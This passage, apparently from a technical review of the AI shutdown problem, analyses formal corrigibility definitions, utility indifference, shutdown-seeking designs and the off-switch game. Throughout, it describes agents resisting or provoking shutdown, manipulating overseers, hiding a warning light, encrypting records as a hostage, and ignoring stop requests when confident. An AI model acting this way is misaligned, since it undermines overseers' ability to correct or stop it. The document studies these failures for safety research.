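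A third theorem addresses the objection that an agent has to give something up to manipulate the button. It shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to prevent or cause a press later. If the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 at this one, it may give up the 50 to avoid being shut down before it can find the 101. Thornley points out that an agent needs some patience to be useful.

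These theorems imply that the same agent may resist shutdown on some days and seek it on others. For example, a trading program might be scored on its final balance and have to keep trading for as long as it runs. It would have a reason to stop its owners from pressing the shutdown button when it expects to make money, and to get them to press it when it expects to lose money.

Training an agent to dislike manipulating the button would violate the third assumption. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident in this approach. An agent trained not to block the button might have learned to avoid only the methods it was trained against, and might still build a decoy button or mislead people. Its aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Utility indifference violates the first assumption instead, which leads to the problems described above. Thornley's later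 work gives up completeness and trains agents to be neutral about how long they run.

Thorstad argues that the first theorem leaves out the most important situation because it describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. A request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, so an agent that cares about the consequences should consider disaster more likely and may then prefer to be off. An agent that cares about human preferences may also object to the act of resisting a request, which violates the third assumption. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict catastrophe, but it relies on the agent caring about people or taking their requests as evidence. Corrigibility is supposed to work even if the developers have failed to build an agent like that.

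### Shutdown as the goal

If an agent is likely to have some preference about shutdown, a designer might choose to make it prefer being off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how little this can take. The paper studies AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general learning agent that no real computer could run, and defines death as receiving no further observations and taking no further actions. A dead agent collects no more rewards, so death has a value of exactly 0.

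Their main results concern a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. Death is worth 0 to this agent. If all its rewards lie between 0 and 1, living is worth more than death, so it avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that a reward of 0.7 becomes −0.3, living has a negative value and the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. In most models of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't affect the agent's behavior. It does here because the value of death stays at 0.

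Martin and colleagues suggest using an agent's drive to shut itself down as a tripwire. An agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so, instead of improving itself until it was a threat to people. Most tripwires require the designer to specify what the agent must not do, and a clever agent might find a way around the specification, but a suicidal agent would have no reason to look for one. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

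Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose using this idea to get useful work from an AI. The AI's only final goal would be to be shut down, and its environment would make shutdown hard to reach until people removed the barriers in return for the work they wanted. For example, developers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. The AI would have to complete the tasks unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and shut itself down.

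"Shutdown-Seeking AI" argues that shutdown is easier to define than a goal like human flourishing, and less likely to lead to endless precautions. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may use more and more resources on checking and making spares. An AI that has shut down can't do this, and a running AI is unlikely to believe wrongly that it has shut down, since it must be running to think about the question.

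Goldstein and Robinson take seriously the objection that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off. They treat this as a problem with the environment, which designers can correct after each failure. If an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing images to get switched off, its developers can shut it down and make sure the next version gains less from misbehaving. One suggestion is to shut the AI down slowly, reducing its computing power until it can do almost nothing but is not quite off. Misbehaving would then be a worse route to shutdown than doing the work.

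This answer works well for disturbing pictures but less well for arson, because the developers learn from the first failure only after the building has burned down. A slow shutdown also deters the AI only if it believes people will go through with it. People facing a dangerous system will want it completely off as soon as possible, and an AI that understands this won't be deterred.

Training might also go wrong in ways specific to this goal. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that learns to value pressing the button and disables the shutdown mechanism so it can keep pressing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that learns to value the steps towards shutdown as if they were shutdown itself, and may then stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

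Even if training succeeds, the agent may not be corrigible. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. The informal definition requires an agent to tolerate being altered as well as being turned off, so an agent that let its developers switch it off at any time could still fail to meet it by resisting correction. Goldstein and Robinson present their proposal as a route to safety that doesn't need corrigibility.

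### Conitzer's safety valve

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of being helpful to people if it fails at the first. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that limit what software can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, fast shutdown button outside it, and the outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. Any capability that would worry the developers should also give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For instance, if they are worried about unrestricted web access, they can set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. The AI does its assigned work if it is too weak to reach the button, but switches itself off if it is dangerously capable.

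Conitzer lists many ways in which this could fail:

- The AI might choose a destructive way of shutting down, such as blowing up the world.
- Before shutting down, it might create other powerful AI systems to make sure that it really has been shut down, and these would keep running.
- It might delay its shutdown while it makes major changes to the world so that its plan is more likely to succeed.
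- People might come to depend on an AI that has never managed to shut itself down, and then one day it does.
- It might spend so much effort trying to escape that it does little useful work.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. The objective can specify a quick and graceful shutdown, although this is hard to define precisely. To reduce the risk of late shutdowns, Conitzer recommends escape puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves. This would not help if a discovery elsewhere suddenly made a puzzle easy, and older versions of the AI might then start shutting down too. The wasted effort seems the easiest to fix, since a well-designed AI should soon give up trying to escape and get on with its work.

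The destructive shutdown and the leftover helper systems matter most for a formal definition. An agent that wrecks a factory's power supply to turn itself off has still shut down. With Carey and Everitt's variable S, S=0 requires helpers that count as subagents to be off too, but it doesn't rule out damage that remains when everything is off. Only the caution condition counts that damage, and it does so on average.

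Conitzer also lists the assumptions that a proof of safety would need. For every dangerous level of capability, there must be a lower level sufficient to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That AI must immediately escape and press the button, and the developers must then immediately stop creating stronger AI. If these assumptions hold, nobody creates a dangerous AI, because a weaker one will have shut itself down first and ended the project. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and intends them to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. *The Law of Stop* (2026) singles out the final assumption as one that no engineer can guarantee. A company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

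The scheme is therefore more convincing as an extra precaution than as a complete solution. Conitzer suggests combining it with other safety methods, so that the shutdown goal matters only if those have failed. But adding it could make things worse by giving an otherwise harmless AI a reason to provoke people into switching it off.

### Whether to ban causing shutdown

The rule that an agent must not cause its shutdown button to be pressed excludes the arsonist, the agent that builds an arm to press its own button if a coin lands tails, and every design in which the agent wants to be off. Thorstad drops this rule so that an agent may encourage people to stop it before a catastrophe, but keeps the other requirements of the shutdown problem.

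The running example supports him, because if the task is harmful and the overseer is overconfident, one true sentence from the agent could lead to a shutdown request and spare the human a loss of 3. An agent with such an overseer may be able to ensure vigilance only by causing a request. A strict ban on causing requests would therefore conflict with shutdown instructability in the cases where shutdown matters most.

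The wording of the ban affects how much it wrongly excludes. The original desideratum forbids *incentives* to cause a press. An agent that reports its faults because it values honesty could meet it, even if its reports often lead people to press the button, because the agent gains nothing from the press itself. An agent that reports the same faults in order to be stopped would violate it, although an observer might see no difference between the two. Thornley's wording forbids *trying* to cause a press, which permits and excludes roughly the same agents.

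A stricter rule would require the agent to keep the probability of a button press constant. This would be easier to check, but it would forbid honest reports as well and could encourage worse behaviour. A commenter on *The shutdown problem: three theorems*, a forum post about Thornley's results, imagines a friendly AI under this rule. Its good work would make people less likely to press the button, so it might stir up fears about AI to compensate, or hide that it had done the work. The commenter adds that such an AI might start by killing everyone, because people's reactions to its actions would keep changing the probability.

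Dropping the ban altogether makes the arsonist count as corrigible again. It shuts down when asked, never tries to prevent a request, and competently pursues its goal, which is to be shut down. Thorstad could reply that he is concerned only with whether people can stop an agent before a catastrophe, and they can certainly stop this one. That is a reasonable limit for his argument about existential risk, but a general definition of corrigibility also has to address lesser harms, such as fires.

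There is a good case for treating an agent that causes its own shutdown differently from one that prevents it. People usually lose some work when an agent shuts down unnecessarily, but they can switch it on again, whereas an agent that prevents shutdown takes away their ability to correct it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives its model agent separate actions for blocking and causing shutdown, and its first formal requirement is that blocking must be a dominated choice once a human has instructed the agent to shut down. A designer could keep an absolute ban on blocking shutdown and apply a more lenient rule to causing it.

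The lenient rule could restrict how the agent makes shutdown more likely, allowing it to give people true and relevant information but not to deceive them, threaten them or create the danger it warns them about. This would permit the true sentence in the running example and exclude the fire. It would also exclude the agent that does +2 of work and then −1 of damage, which the caution condition allows.

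However, this rule requires a definition of deception, and true statements can mislead. An agent that seeks shutdown could search a thousand of its log entries and show its overseer only the three that look alarming. Those entries would be genuine, but the overseer might shut down a system that was working well.

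## Agents that obey every request but arrange not to be asked

An agent that has an incentive to keep running can also show its overseer only the log entries that look reassuring. If nobody asks it to stop, it can obey every request and still keep running. An agent can get the same result without misleading anyone by making its shutdown so harmful that no sensible person would ask for it. Carey and Everitt require vigilance to exclude agents that mislead the overseer, and caution to exclude agents that make themselves indispensable.

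### Keeping the overseer from asking

In the running example, the agent's task is equally likely to be worth +1 or −3 to the human, and having the agent off is worth 0. Suppose the agent knows which kind of task it has but always tells the overseer that the task is good. The overseer believes this and never asks the agent to stop. The human then gets −1 on average, the same as they would get from an agent that ignored every request.

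This agent is still obedient, even though it prevents requests from being made, because obedience depends only on what it would do if a request came. The weaker form of obedience covers only requests that are actually made, so an agent that prevents every request meets it even if it would have ignored them all.

Vigilance excludes the lying agent because the condition doesn't depend on what the overseer believes. Carey and Everitt calculate expected utility from the agent's actual policy and the information the human has. This agent always reports that the task is good, so its report carries no information, and the expected utility of letting it continue is still −1. Stopping is worth 0, so a vigilant overseer would ask the agent to stop. This overseer doesn't, so the agent's policy fails to ensure vigilance.

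The agent could meet the condition by telling the truth, or by saying nothing to an overseer nervous enough to stop it every time. The clause makes the agent partly responsible for keeping its overseer attentive. If the overseer falls asleep, the agent has to wake them, shut down, or do only work expected to be no worse than stopping. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition requires constant supervision, which may be impractical in some settings.

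### Manipulation by agents that don't mind being shut down

Removing whatever the agent gains from staying on may not prevent this kind of lying. Utility indifference removes that gain by compensating the agent for being shut down, but Carey and Everitt show in their Example 25 that the agent may still manipulate people. The same example shows that causal indifference, an improved version they credit to Jessica Taylor, doesn't prevent this either.

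Causal indifference uses one reward function for the normal task, R_N, and another for shutting down, R_S. In its simplest form, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)].

The agent plans for one world in which nobody asks it to stop and another in which somebody does. The designer fixes how much each world counts, so the agent can't raise its score by making a request less likely. Unlike an agent with ordinary utility indifference, it also has a reason to remain able to shut down and to avoid building subagents that ignore commands, because a request always occurs in one of the two worlds.

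Taylor's 2016 post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, argues that an agent built this way calculates as if an outside force set the button, so in its calculation the button's position no longer reflects what people want. The agent may then prepare for strange situations, such as one in which people try to press the button, find that it won't go down, and resort to bombs. Telling people not to use bombs would be a brittle fix, and the post leaves open whether any form of indifference avoids the problem.

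In Example 25, a human is equally likely to want the agent on or off. They ask for shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask. The agent gets a reward for running when nobody has asked it to stop, and a bonus for having manipulated the human. For instance, a shopping assistant might earn commission from a sales pitch that also leaves customers too confused to judge whether the assistant is any good.

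The equations for this example, in both the paper and Carey's thesis, do not match its description in words. The payoffs below are reconstructed to fit the description and give the published result. If the agent runs, the human gets +3 if they want it on and −4 if they want it off. If the agent is off, the human gets 0. A manipulated human asks for shutdown at random, with probability 1/2.

| Agent | Human wants it on | Human wants it off | Average |
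|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys and does not manipulate | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Obeys and manipulates | +1.5 | −2 | −0.25 |

In this version, the manipulated human asks for shutdown half the time, just as often as before, so counting the requests would not reveal the manipulation. The harm arises because the requests no longer come when the human needs them.

An agent with either form of indifference chooses the manipulative policy. Suppose running is worth 1 to the agent if nobody has asked it to stop, manipulation earns a bonus of 0.1, and staying on after a request lowers its score by 1. Under causal indifference, an agent that obeys without manipulating scores 1, and one that obeys and manipulates scores 1.1. Ignoring requests as well would reduce this to 0.1, so the agent obeys. An agent with utility indifference behaves the same way because it evaluates its first action as if no request will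 come, and manipulation again raises its score from 1 to 1.1. The agent manipulates for any bonus above zero, even though this leaves the human worse off by 1.75.

The agent manipulates people to gain something other than staying on, and they lose control of it as a side effect. It would pass an incentive test applied to the shutdown request, because it gains nothing by influencing the request.

Ensured vigilance requires that the human always ask the agent to shut down when they want it off. The condition excludes this agent because, in a quarter of cases, the human wants it off but does not ask. Carey and Everitt's algorithm would therefore return the policy that obeys without manipulating, even though that policy does not earn the bonus.

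Causal indifference can provably produce a shutdown-instructable policy, but only under two assumptions. At least one obedient policy must exist, and the policies that score best under causal indifference must already be cautious and ensure human vigilance. Causal indifference therefore provides only obedience, and the designer must find another way to keep the human informed.

### Making shutdown too costly

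Suppose the overseer in the running example knows that the task is harmful, but the agent warns them that switching it off will erase the company's records. Losing the records would leave the human at −4, while letting the task continue would leave the human at −3, so the overseer decides not to ask for shutdown.

If the agent is bluffing, being off is worth 0. Continuing is worse than stopping, so the overseer ought to ask it to shut down, and the agent fails the vigilance condition. But suppose the agent has installed a simple script that erases the records when it shuts down. The overseer is then right not to ask, so vigilance holds. Obedience holds too, because the agent would still shut down if asked.

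The human now gets +1 from a good task and −3 from a harmful one, an average of −1. With the agent off, they would get −4 either way. The agent is even non-obstructive, because the human does better with it on than off. It passes all three tests, although the human would have been better off if they had never had it.

An agent could reach the same position without making threats. A payroll system could do its job for ten years, until everyone who knew how to pay the staff without it has left. Caution excludes the agent with the script because the human's average value when that agent is off is −4, which is below the neutral level.

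Caution also excludes agents that make shutdown only moderately harmful. The following table shows how the running example changes with how harmful it is for the agent to be off, assuming an informed overseer who asks for shutdown only when vigilance requires it.

| Cost of being off | Overseer's response to a harmful task | Average with this agent | Average if it is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops it | +0.5 | 0 |
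| 1 | Stops it | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Stops it | −0.5 | −2 |
| 4 | Lets it continue | −1 | −4 |

When each stop reduces the human's utility by 2, the overseer still stops every harmful task, but the human loses on average. The agent is non-obstructive in every row and cautious only in the first. When the reduction is 1, the human's average utility is 0, so the agent is beneficial even though it is not cautious.

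The clause has a drawback because it counts all dependence against the agent, including dependence the agent did not create. For example, a patient with a pacemaker may die if it stops. The pacemaker fails caution if the designer sets the neutral level at the patient's present health, even though it has improved the patient's condition, but passes if the neutral level is the patient's condition without a pacemaker. The result therefore depends on a choice the designer makes before looking at the agent's behaviour.

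### Why the three clauses guarantee benefit

Carey and Everitt prove in Proposition 6 that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial. The proof divides everything the human might see into cases where letting the agent continue is expected to be worse than stopping it and cases where it isn't, and then takes four steps.

1. Where continuing is expected to be worse, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent shuts down. The human therefore gets exactly what they would get if the agent were off.
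2. In every other case, continuing is expected to be at least as good as having the agent off. This is simply how the proof defines these cases.
3. Averaging over all the cases gives E[U] ≥ E[U with S=0 imposed].
4. Caution makes the right-hand side at least 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

The third step relies on the human seeing the evidence and deciding whether to ask before the agent makes its second decision, so imposing shutdown afterwards can't change what the human saw. Without this order, the cases might occur with different probabilities when the agent is off, and the averages would not be comparable.

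In the original running example, the chain of inequalities is 0.5 ≥ 0 ≥ 0. When being off has a value of −4, the first three steps still hold and give −1 ≥ −4. Only the fourth step fails, because −4 is less than 0. Obedience and vigilance together ensure that the human does no worse than with the agent off, and caution ensures that having it off is acceptable.

### Obedience, vigilance and changes of mind

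Non-obstruction requires the same inequality as the third step, but for a range of values the human might have had. Michael Dennis suggested, in a comment on Alexander Turner's original proposal, that corrigibility might be the only way for an agent to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 partly confirms this by equating non-obstruction with obedience and ensured vigilance, but the equivalence covers only changes in the human's values and behaviour that preserve vigilance.

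A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant in every situation where they were vigilant before. For example, a user who grows tired of a chatbot might start asking it to stop, which preserves vigilance, but continuing to talk to it out of habit would not. The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance is necessary because even a perfectly obedient agent is no help to someone who hates what it is doing and never asks it to stop. Without this restriction, almost no agent that did any work could meet the definition.

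The proof of one direction of the theorem starts with an agent that is obedient and ensures vigilance, then changes the human's values and behaviour. The agent remains obedient because do(H=0) imposes a request regardless of how the human now decides whether to make one. The human remains vigilant because the theorem considers only changes that preserve vigilance. The first three steps of the previous proof therefore also apply to the changed human.

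For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a policy that fails one of the two conditions and construct a human for whom it does badly. If the policy fails to ensure vigilance, then in some situation the human ought to ask for shutdown but doesn't, and the agent stays on. They give the human new values under which staying on in such situations is extremely harmful. If the policy is disobedient, then in some situation the agent might ignore a request. They have the human make a request in that situation and make ignoring it extremely harmful. This change is allowed because asking more often cannot make the human less vigilant.

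The size of the cost is unlimited, so even a very rare failure is enough. Suppose an agent gives the human an average of +0.5 in 999 situations out of 1,000 but ignores requests in the remaining one. If being ignored costs 1,000, the human's expected utility is

0.999 × 0.5 − 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ −0.5,

which is worse than the 0 they would get with the agent off. For this reason, Carey and Everitt argue that the definition has to demand certainty. Their argument is right if the agent must be safe for a human with any values at all. A designer who knows roughly what people want might reasonably accept a rare lapse, because few real people would lose 1,000 units of utility when a chatbot ignored them once.

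The equivalence does not include caution, because non-obstruction compares the human's outcomes with the agent on and off only after the agent has made its first decision, so any damage from that decision affects both outcomes. Once the agent has installed the script that erases the records, the human gets −1 with the agent on and −4 with it off. The comparison therefore favours leaving the agent on, even though it caused the problem. Caution instead compares the human's outcome with the agent off to a fixed neutral level.

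Caution could not simply be added to the theorem, either. If a human came to value every outcome at −100 when the agent is off, no agent could be cautious for that person, not even one that is always off. Yet an agent that is always off is non-obstructive whatever anyone wants. Caution depends on where zero is, and a change of values can move every outcome below it. A condition that has to hold under every change of values can therefore compare the agent only with alternatives judged by the same values.

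### Averages that conceal a hostage

Even with all three clauses in place, an agent can hold people hostage some of the time. In an example original to this report, an agent manages a company's records in one of two equally likely situations. In situation A, it organises them so well that the company benefits by 4 whether the agent is on or off. In situation B, it encrypts the records, keeps the only key, and charges the company heavily for access.

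| | Agent running | Agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Situation A | +4 | +4 |
| Situation B | −3 | −4 |
| Average | +0.5 | 0 |

The agent shuts down whenever anyone asks, so it is obedient. Continuing is never worse than stopping in either situation, so a vigilant human never has to ask. Being off is worth 0 on average, so the agent is cautious. It is therefore shutdown instructable, and it is beneficial because its average outcome is +0.5. But in situation B, the agent leaves the company with a loss of 3, and switching it off would only make things worse. The agent still meets the definitions because the good outcome in A offsets the bad one in B when they are averaged.

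A natural repair is to require caution in every situation that the human can recognise:

E[U with S=0 imposed | what the human sees] ≥ 0.

This excludes the agent if the company can tell that it is in situation B, because being off there is worth −4. This also strengthens Proposition 6, because the same proof, applied separately to each thing the human might see, shows that the human's expected outcome is at or above the neutral level in every situation the human can recognise.

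The repair would also exclude some helpful agents, because payoffs alone don't show whether an agent caused the danger it is reducing. Suppose a robot arrives at a burning house. The owner's payoff will be −4 if the robot is off and −3 if it fights the fire. These payoffs are the same as in situation B, so the robot fails the stricter condition even though it did not start the fire.

To distinguish the robot from the agent that encrypted the records, a definition would have to account for what being off would have been worth if the agent had done nothing at its first decision. That value is still −4 for the robot but might be 0 for the other agent. This comparison requires a definition of doing nothing, and choosing that baseline causes the same difficulties as it does for penalties on an agent's impact.

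The agent also passes the stricter condition if the company sees the same thing in both situations, because the average value of being off is then 0 again.

Vigilance has a similar weakness, because it averages over everything the human can't distinguish. Suppose nine in ten tasks in the running example are now good, and a warning light comes on whenever a task is harmful. With the light working, the overseer stops the harmful tasks and averages 0.9 × 1 = +0.9. The agent disconnects the light. The overseer can no longer tell the tasks apart, and letting every task go ahead is worth

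0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6.

This is better than 0, so a vigilant overseer no longer has to ask for shutdown. The agent is obedient and cautious, and it avoids being stopped in one case out of ten by hiding the evidence.

Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. This holds when the remaining evidence still favours stopping, as it does when half the tasks are harmful, but not in the warning-light example, where the agent's usual good work gives the overseer a sound reason to let it continue. The overseer still benefits, as guaranteed, because +0.6 is positive, but loses 0.3 and the ability to stop the tasks they would have wanted to stop.

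A stronger vigilance condition could require the human to ask for shutdown whenever stopping would be better given everything the agent knows. Disconnecting the light would then be useless, because the agent would still have to make sure the human asked for shutdown on the harmful tasks. But this condition would be very demanding for an agent that knew much more than its overseer. The agent would have to explain evidence that the overseer might not understand, or find another way to get them to make the right request, and some of those ways would be manipulative.

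### Manipulation offset by benefits

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition permits some manipulation. An agent may influence a person's mood, preferences, or instructions about matters other than shutdown. In their example, the agent cures cancer but also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. The definition allows this as long as the agent does enough good that letting it continue is better than stopping it.

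Suppose the cure is worth +10 to the human and the manipulation is worth -2. Letting the agent continue is then worth +8 and stopping it is worth 0, so a vigilant human doesn't have to ask for shutdown even if they know exactly what the agent is doing. They would prefer the cure without the manipulation, but in the model they can only leave the agent on or turn it off. An agent that does more good can therefore manipulate the human more before a vigilant human has to ask for shutdown.

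An agent may even manipulate people into being vigilant, for example by frightening a careless user into checking its work. The definition would allow this if the agent did enough good to make up for the fright. The vigilance clause covers whether the human makes the necessary requests but does not restrict how the agent brings this about.

Carey and Everitt defend the definition by arguing that the main danger with shutdown is an agent that manipulates people to avoid it. This is a sensible priority, but it is worrying that the definition leaves out gaining computing power. They treat their two-decision model as a snapshot of a longer interaction, with everything the agent has done so far counting as its first decision. Computing power obtained now could make the agent harder to oversee later. The comparison between continuing and stopping accounts for this only if the human's utility, U,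 includes the later consequences.

The definition takes U as given, so the designer also has to decide which preferences count when a person's preferences change. Suppose a chatbot gradually teaches its user to enjoy flattery they would once have found embarrassing. The conversation is worth continuing by the user's new preferences but not by their old ones. If the new ones count, the chatbot can meet the vigilance condition by changing what its user wants.

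A ban on all influence would also exclude useful agents, because curing someone's cancer is likely to change their mood and plans. The informal definition from Soares and colleagues is narrower. It forbids attempts to manipulate or deceive the programmers, even if the agent also does good. The cancer-curing agent, which manipulates people to get computing power, fails this definition if those people are its programmers. Carey and Everitt note that formalizing this definition directly would probably require a formal account of intent. Such an account would exclude an agent that confuses people on purpose, but it might not exclude the shopping assistant, which is only trying to make a sale.

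## Agents that decide for the human when correction is needed

The shopping assistant left its customers unable to ask for what they needed, then obeyed the requests they did make. Other agents interfere with people's requests without leaving anyone worse off, because they work out what people want and do that instead. They stop at the right times even though nobody can tell them to. As long as they are right about what people want, their results can be as good as an obedient agent's.

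### Shutdown alignment and the manipulate-invert chatbot

Shutdown alignment means shutting down whenever that is better for the human. Formally, the following must hold for everything the human might see:

If, given what the human sees, the expected value of U is lower than it would be with S=0 imposed, then S=0 with probability 1 given what the human sees.

The first half of the definition of shutdown alignment is the same as in the vigilance condition. Vigilance then requires the human to ask for shutdown, whereas shutdown alignment requires the agent to be off, regardless of the human's request, H. Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown-instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, and that any policy that is both cautious and shutdown aligned is beneficial.

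A policy called manipulate-invert shows what is missing. In the example, a chatbot's user is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from the conversation. The chatbot manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask.

| User | Honest, obedient chatbot | Manipulate-invert chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from talking | User asks it to continue, it continues: +1 | User asks it to stop, it continues: +1 |
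| Loses from talking | User asks it to stop, it stops: 0 | User asks it to continue, it stops: 0 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The manipulate-invert chatbot is shutdown aligned. It also meets the vigilance condition, because it always stops when it should and so the user never needs to ask. It is cautious because having it off has a value of 0. It fails only the obedience condition, because it would be certain to keep talking if a shutdown request were forced to occur.

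The difference matters when the user changes their mind. Suppose the user now cares only about being obeyed, and gets +1 if the chatbot does what they ask and −1 if it doesn't. The manipulate-invert chatbot always does the opposite, so the user gets −1. If the chatbot were off, the half of users who ask it to stop would get +1 and the other half would get −1, for an average of 0. This user is therefore worse off with the chatbot on than off, and Carey and Everitt conclude in Proposition 15 that shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction. The user in this example is still vigilant, so an agent that was obedient and ensured vigilance would have satisfied non-obstruction.

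Shutdown alignment also depends on what the human sees, not on what the agent knows. The agent that disconnected the warning light knowingly carries out harmful tasks, but it is still shutdown aligned because its overseer can't tell those tasks from harmless ones and gains on average.

### The off-switch game

Nobody is likely to build a manipulate-invert chatbot on purpose. A more natural way to end up with an agent that decides for people is to have it learn what they value and pursue that. Supporters hope the agent will listen to people because it is unsure what they want.

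*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models whether a robot will let a human switch it off as a game between the two. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U_a. It can bypass its off switch and act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's only goal is to maximize the human's utility, but only the human knows U_a.

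A rational human lets the action go ahead if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad. Waiting therefore secures the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Theorem 1 states that the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

min{E[U_a | U_a > 0] × P(U_a > 0), E[−U_a | U_a < 0] × P(U_a < 0)}.

The first term is what the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than switching off or acting at once. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly best.

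In the running example, the task is worth +1 if it is good and −3 if it is bad. If the agent believes with probability p that the task is good, acting at once is worth 4p − 3 and waiting for a perfect overseer is worth p. The gain from waiting is the smaller of p and 3(1 − p). The last column of the table shows what waiting is worth if the overseer makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

| Agent's confidence that the task is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect overseer | Wait for an overseer who errs 5% of the time |
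|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.939 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.949 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

With a perfect overseer, the gain from waiting falls from 0.3 at 90% confidence to 0.003 at 99.9% and zero at 100%. At 99.9% confidence or higher, a delay that loses 0.01 in value would make the agent act at once. With the fallible overseer, the agent prefers to act at once when it is more than about 98.3% confident.

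The same agent would also ignore a request to stop after hearing it. Suppose the overseer, who is wrong 5% of the time, tells the agent to stop a task that it is 99.9% confident is good. The agent's confidence falls only to 98.1%, so it concludes that the overseer is probably mistaken and continues the task.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think this is always a fault. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not show the toddler a big red off switch. They derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U_a follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting is σ² times a measure of how closely the human's decision tracks the action's value, minus |μ| times the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore gains more from waiting when it is more uncertain, and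 less when the human's judgement is poor. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes the choice as depending on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the human's. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is boundedly rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

Designing the robot to stay permanently unsure makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. A more uncertain robot kept its off switch but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

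The argument for waiting applies the standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it well. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI might still not defer. It might not value learning, although the theorem assumes it does. Even if it does value learning, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

### Fully updated deference

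In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide for itself whether to act.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. Suppose programmers tell an AI that it should let them shut it down because they know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. An AI that accepts this would do even better to learn the missing information by observing the programmers. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it has "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer.

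Ignoring people may do them little harm if the agent has correctly learned what they want, except when they simply want to be obeyed. But people may also know something about the world that the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that understood its user's values perfectly could still choose a plan the user knows to be disastrous. An agent that knows its user may have information it lacks still has a reason to listen.

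The objection is much stronger if the agent has learned the wrong thing. An agent learns values by using a rule, supplied by its designers, to infer what people want from observations of them. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* argues that people need to be able to correct the agent because the rule itself may be wrong. An agent that treats the rule as given will learn everything the rule allows it to learn from its programmers and then ignore them.

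Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to listen to people's opinions on that, but its designers made it certain that it should make paperclips, so it has no reason to listen to people who don't want them.

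### A faulty starting point

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses the possible consequences of such a mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In this framework, an agent tries to maximise a person's reward while learning from their behaviour what that reward is.

In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the agent's reward function, so that the agent values the −50 outcome at +54. An agent with this error takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it expects that action to be worth either 2 or 54, and the safe one only 1.

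The disaster happens in 5% of cases, when the error is present and the risky action is the bad one. This adds 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average. The person can get at most 2 in each of the other cases, which adds at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so they lose on average whatever they do.

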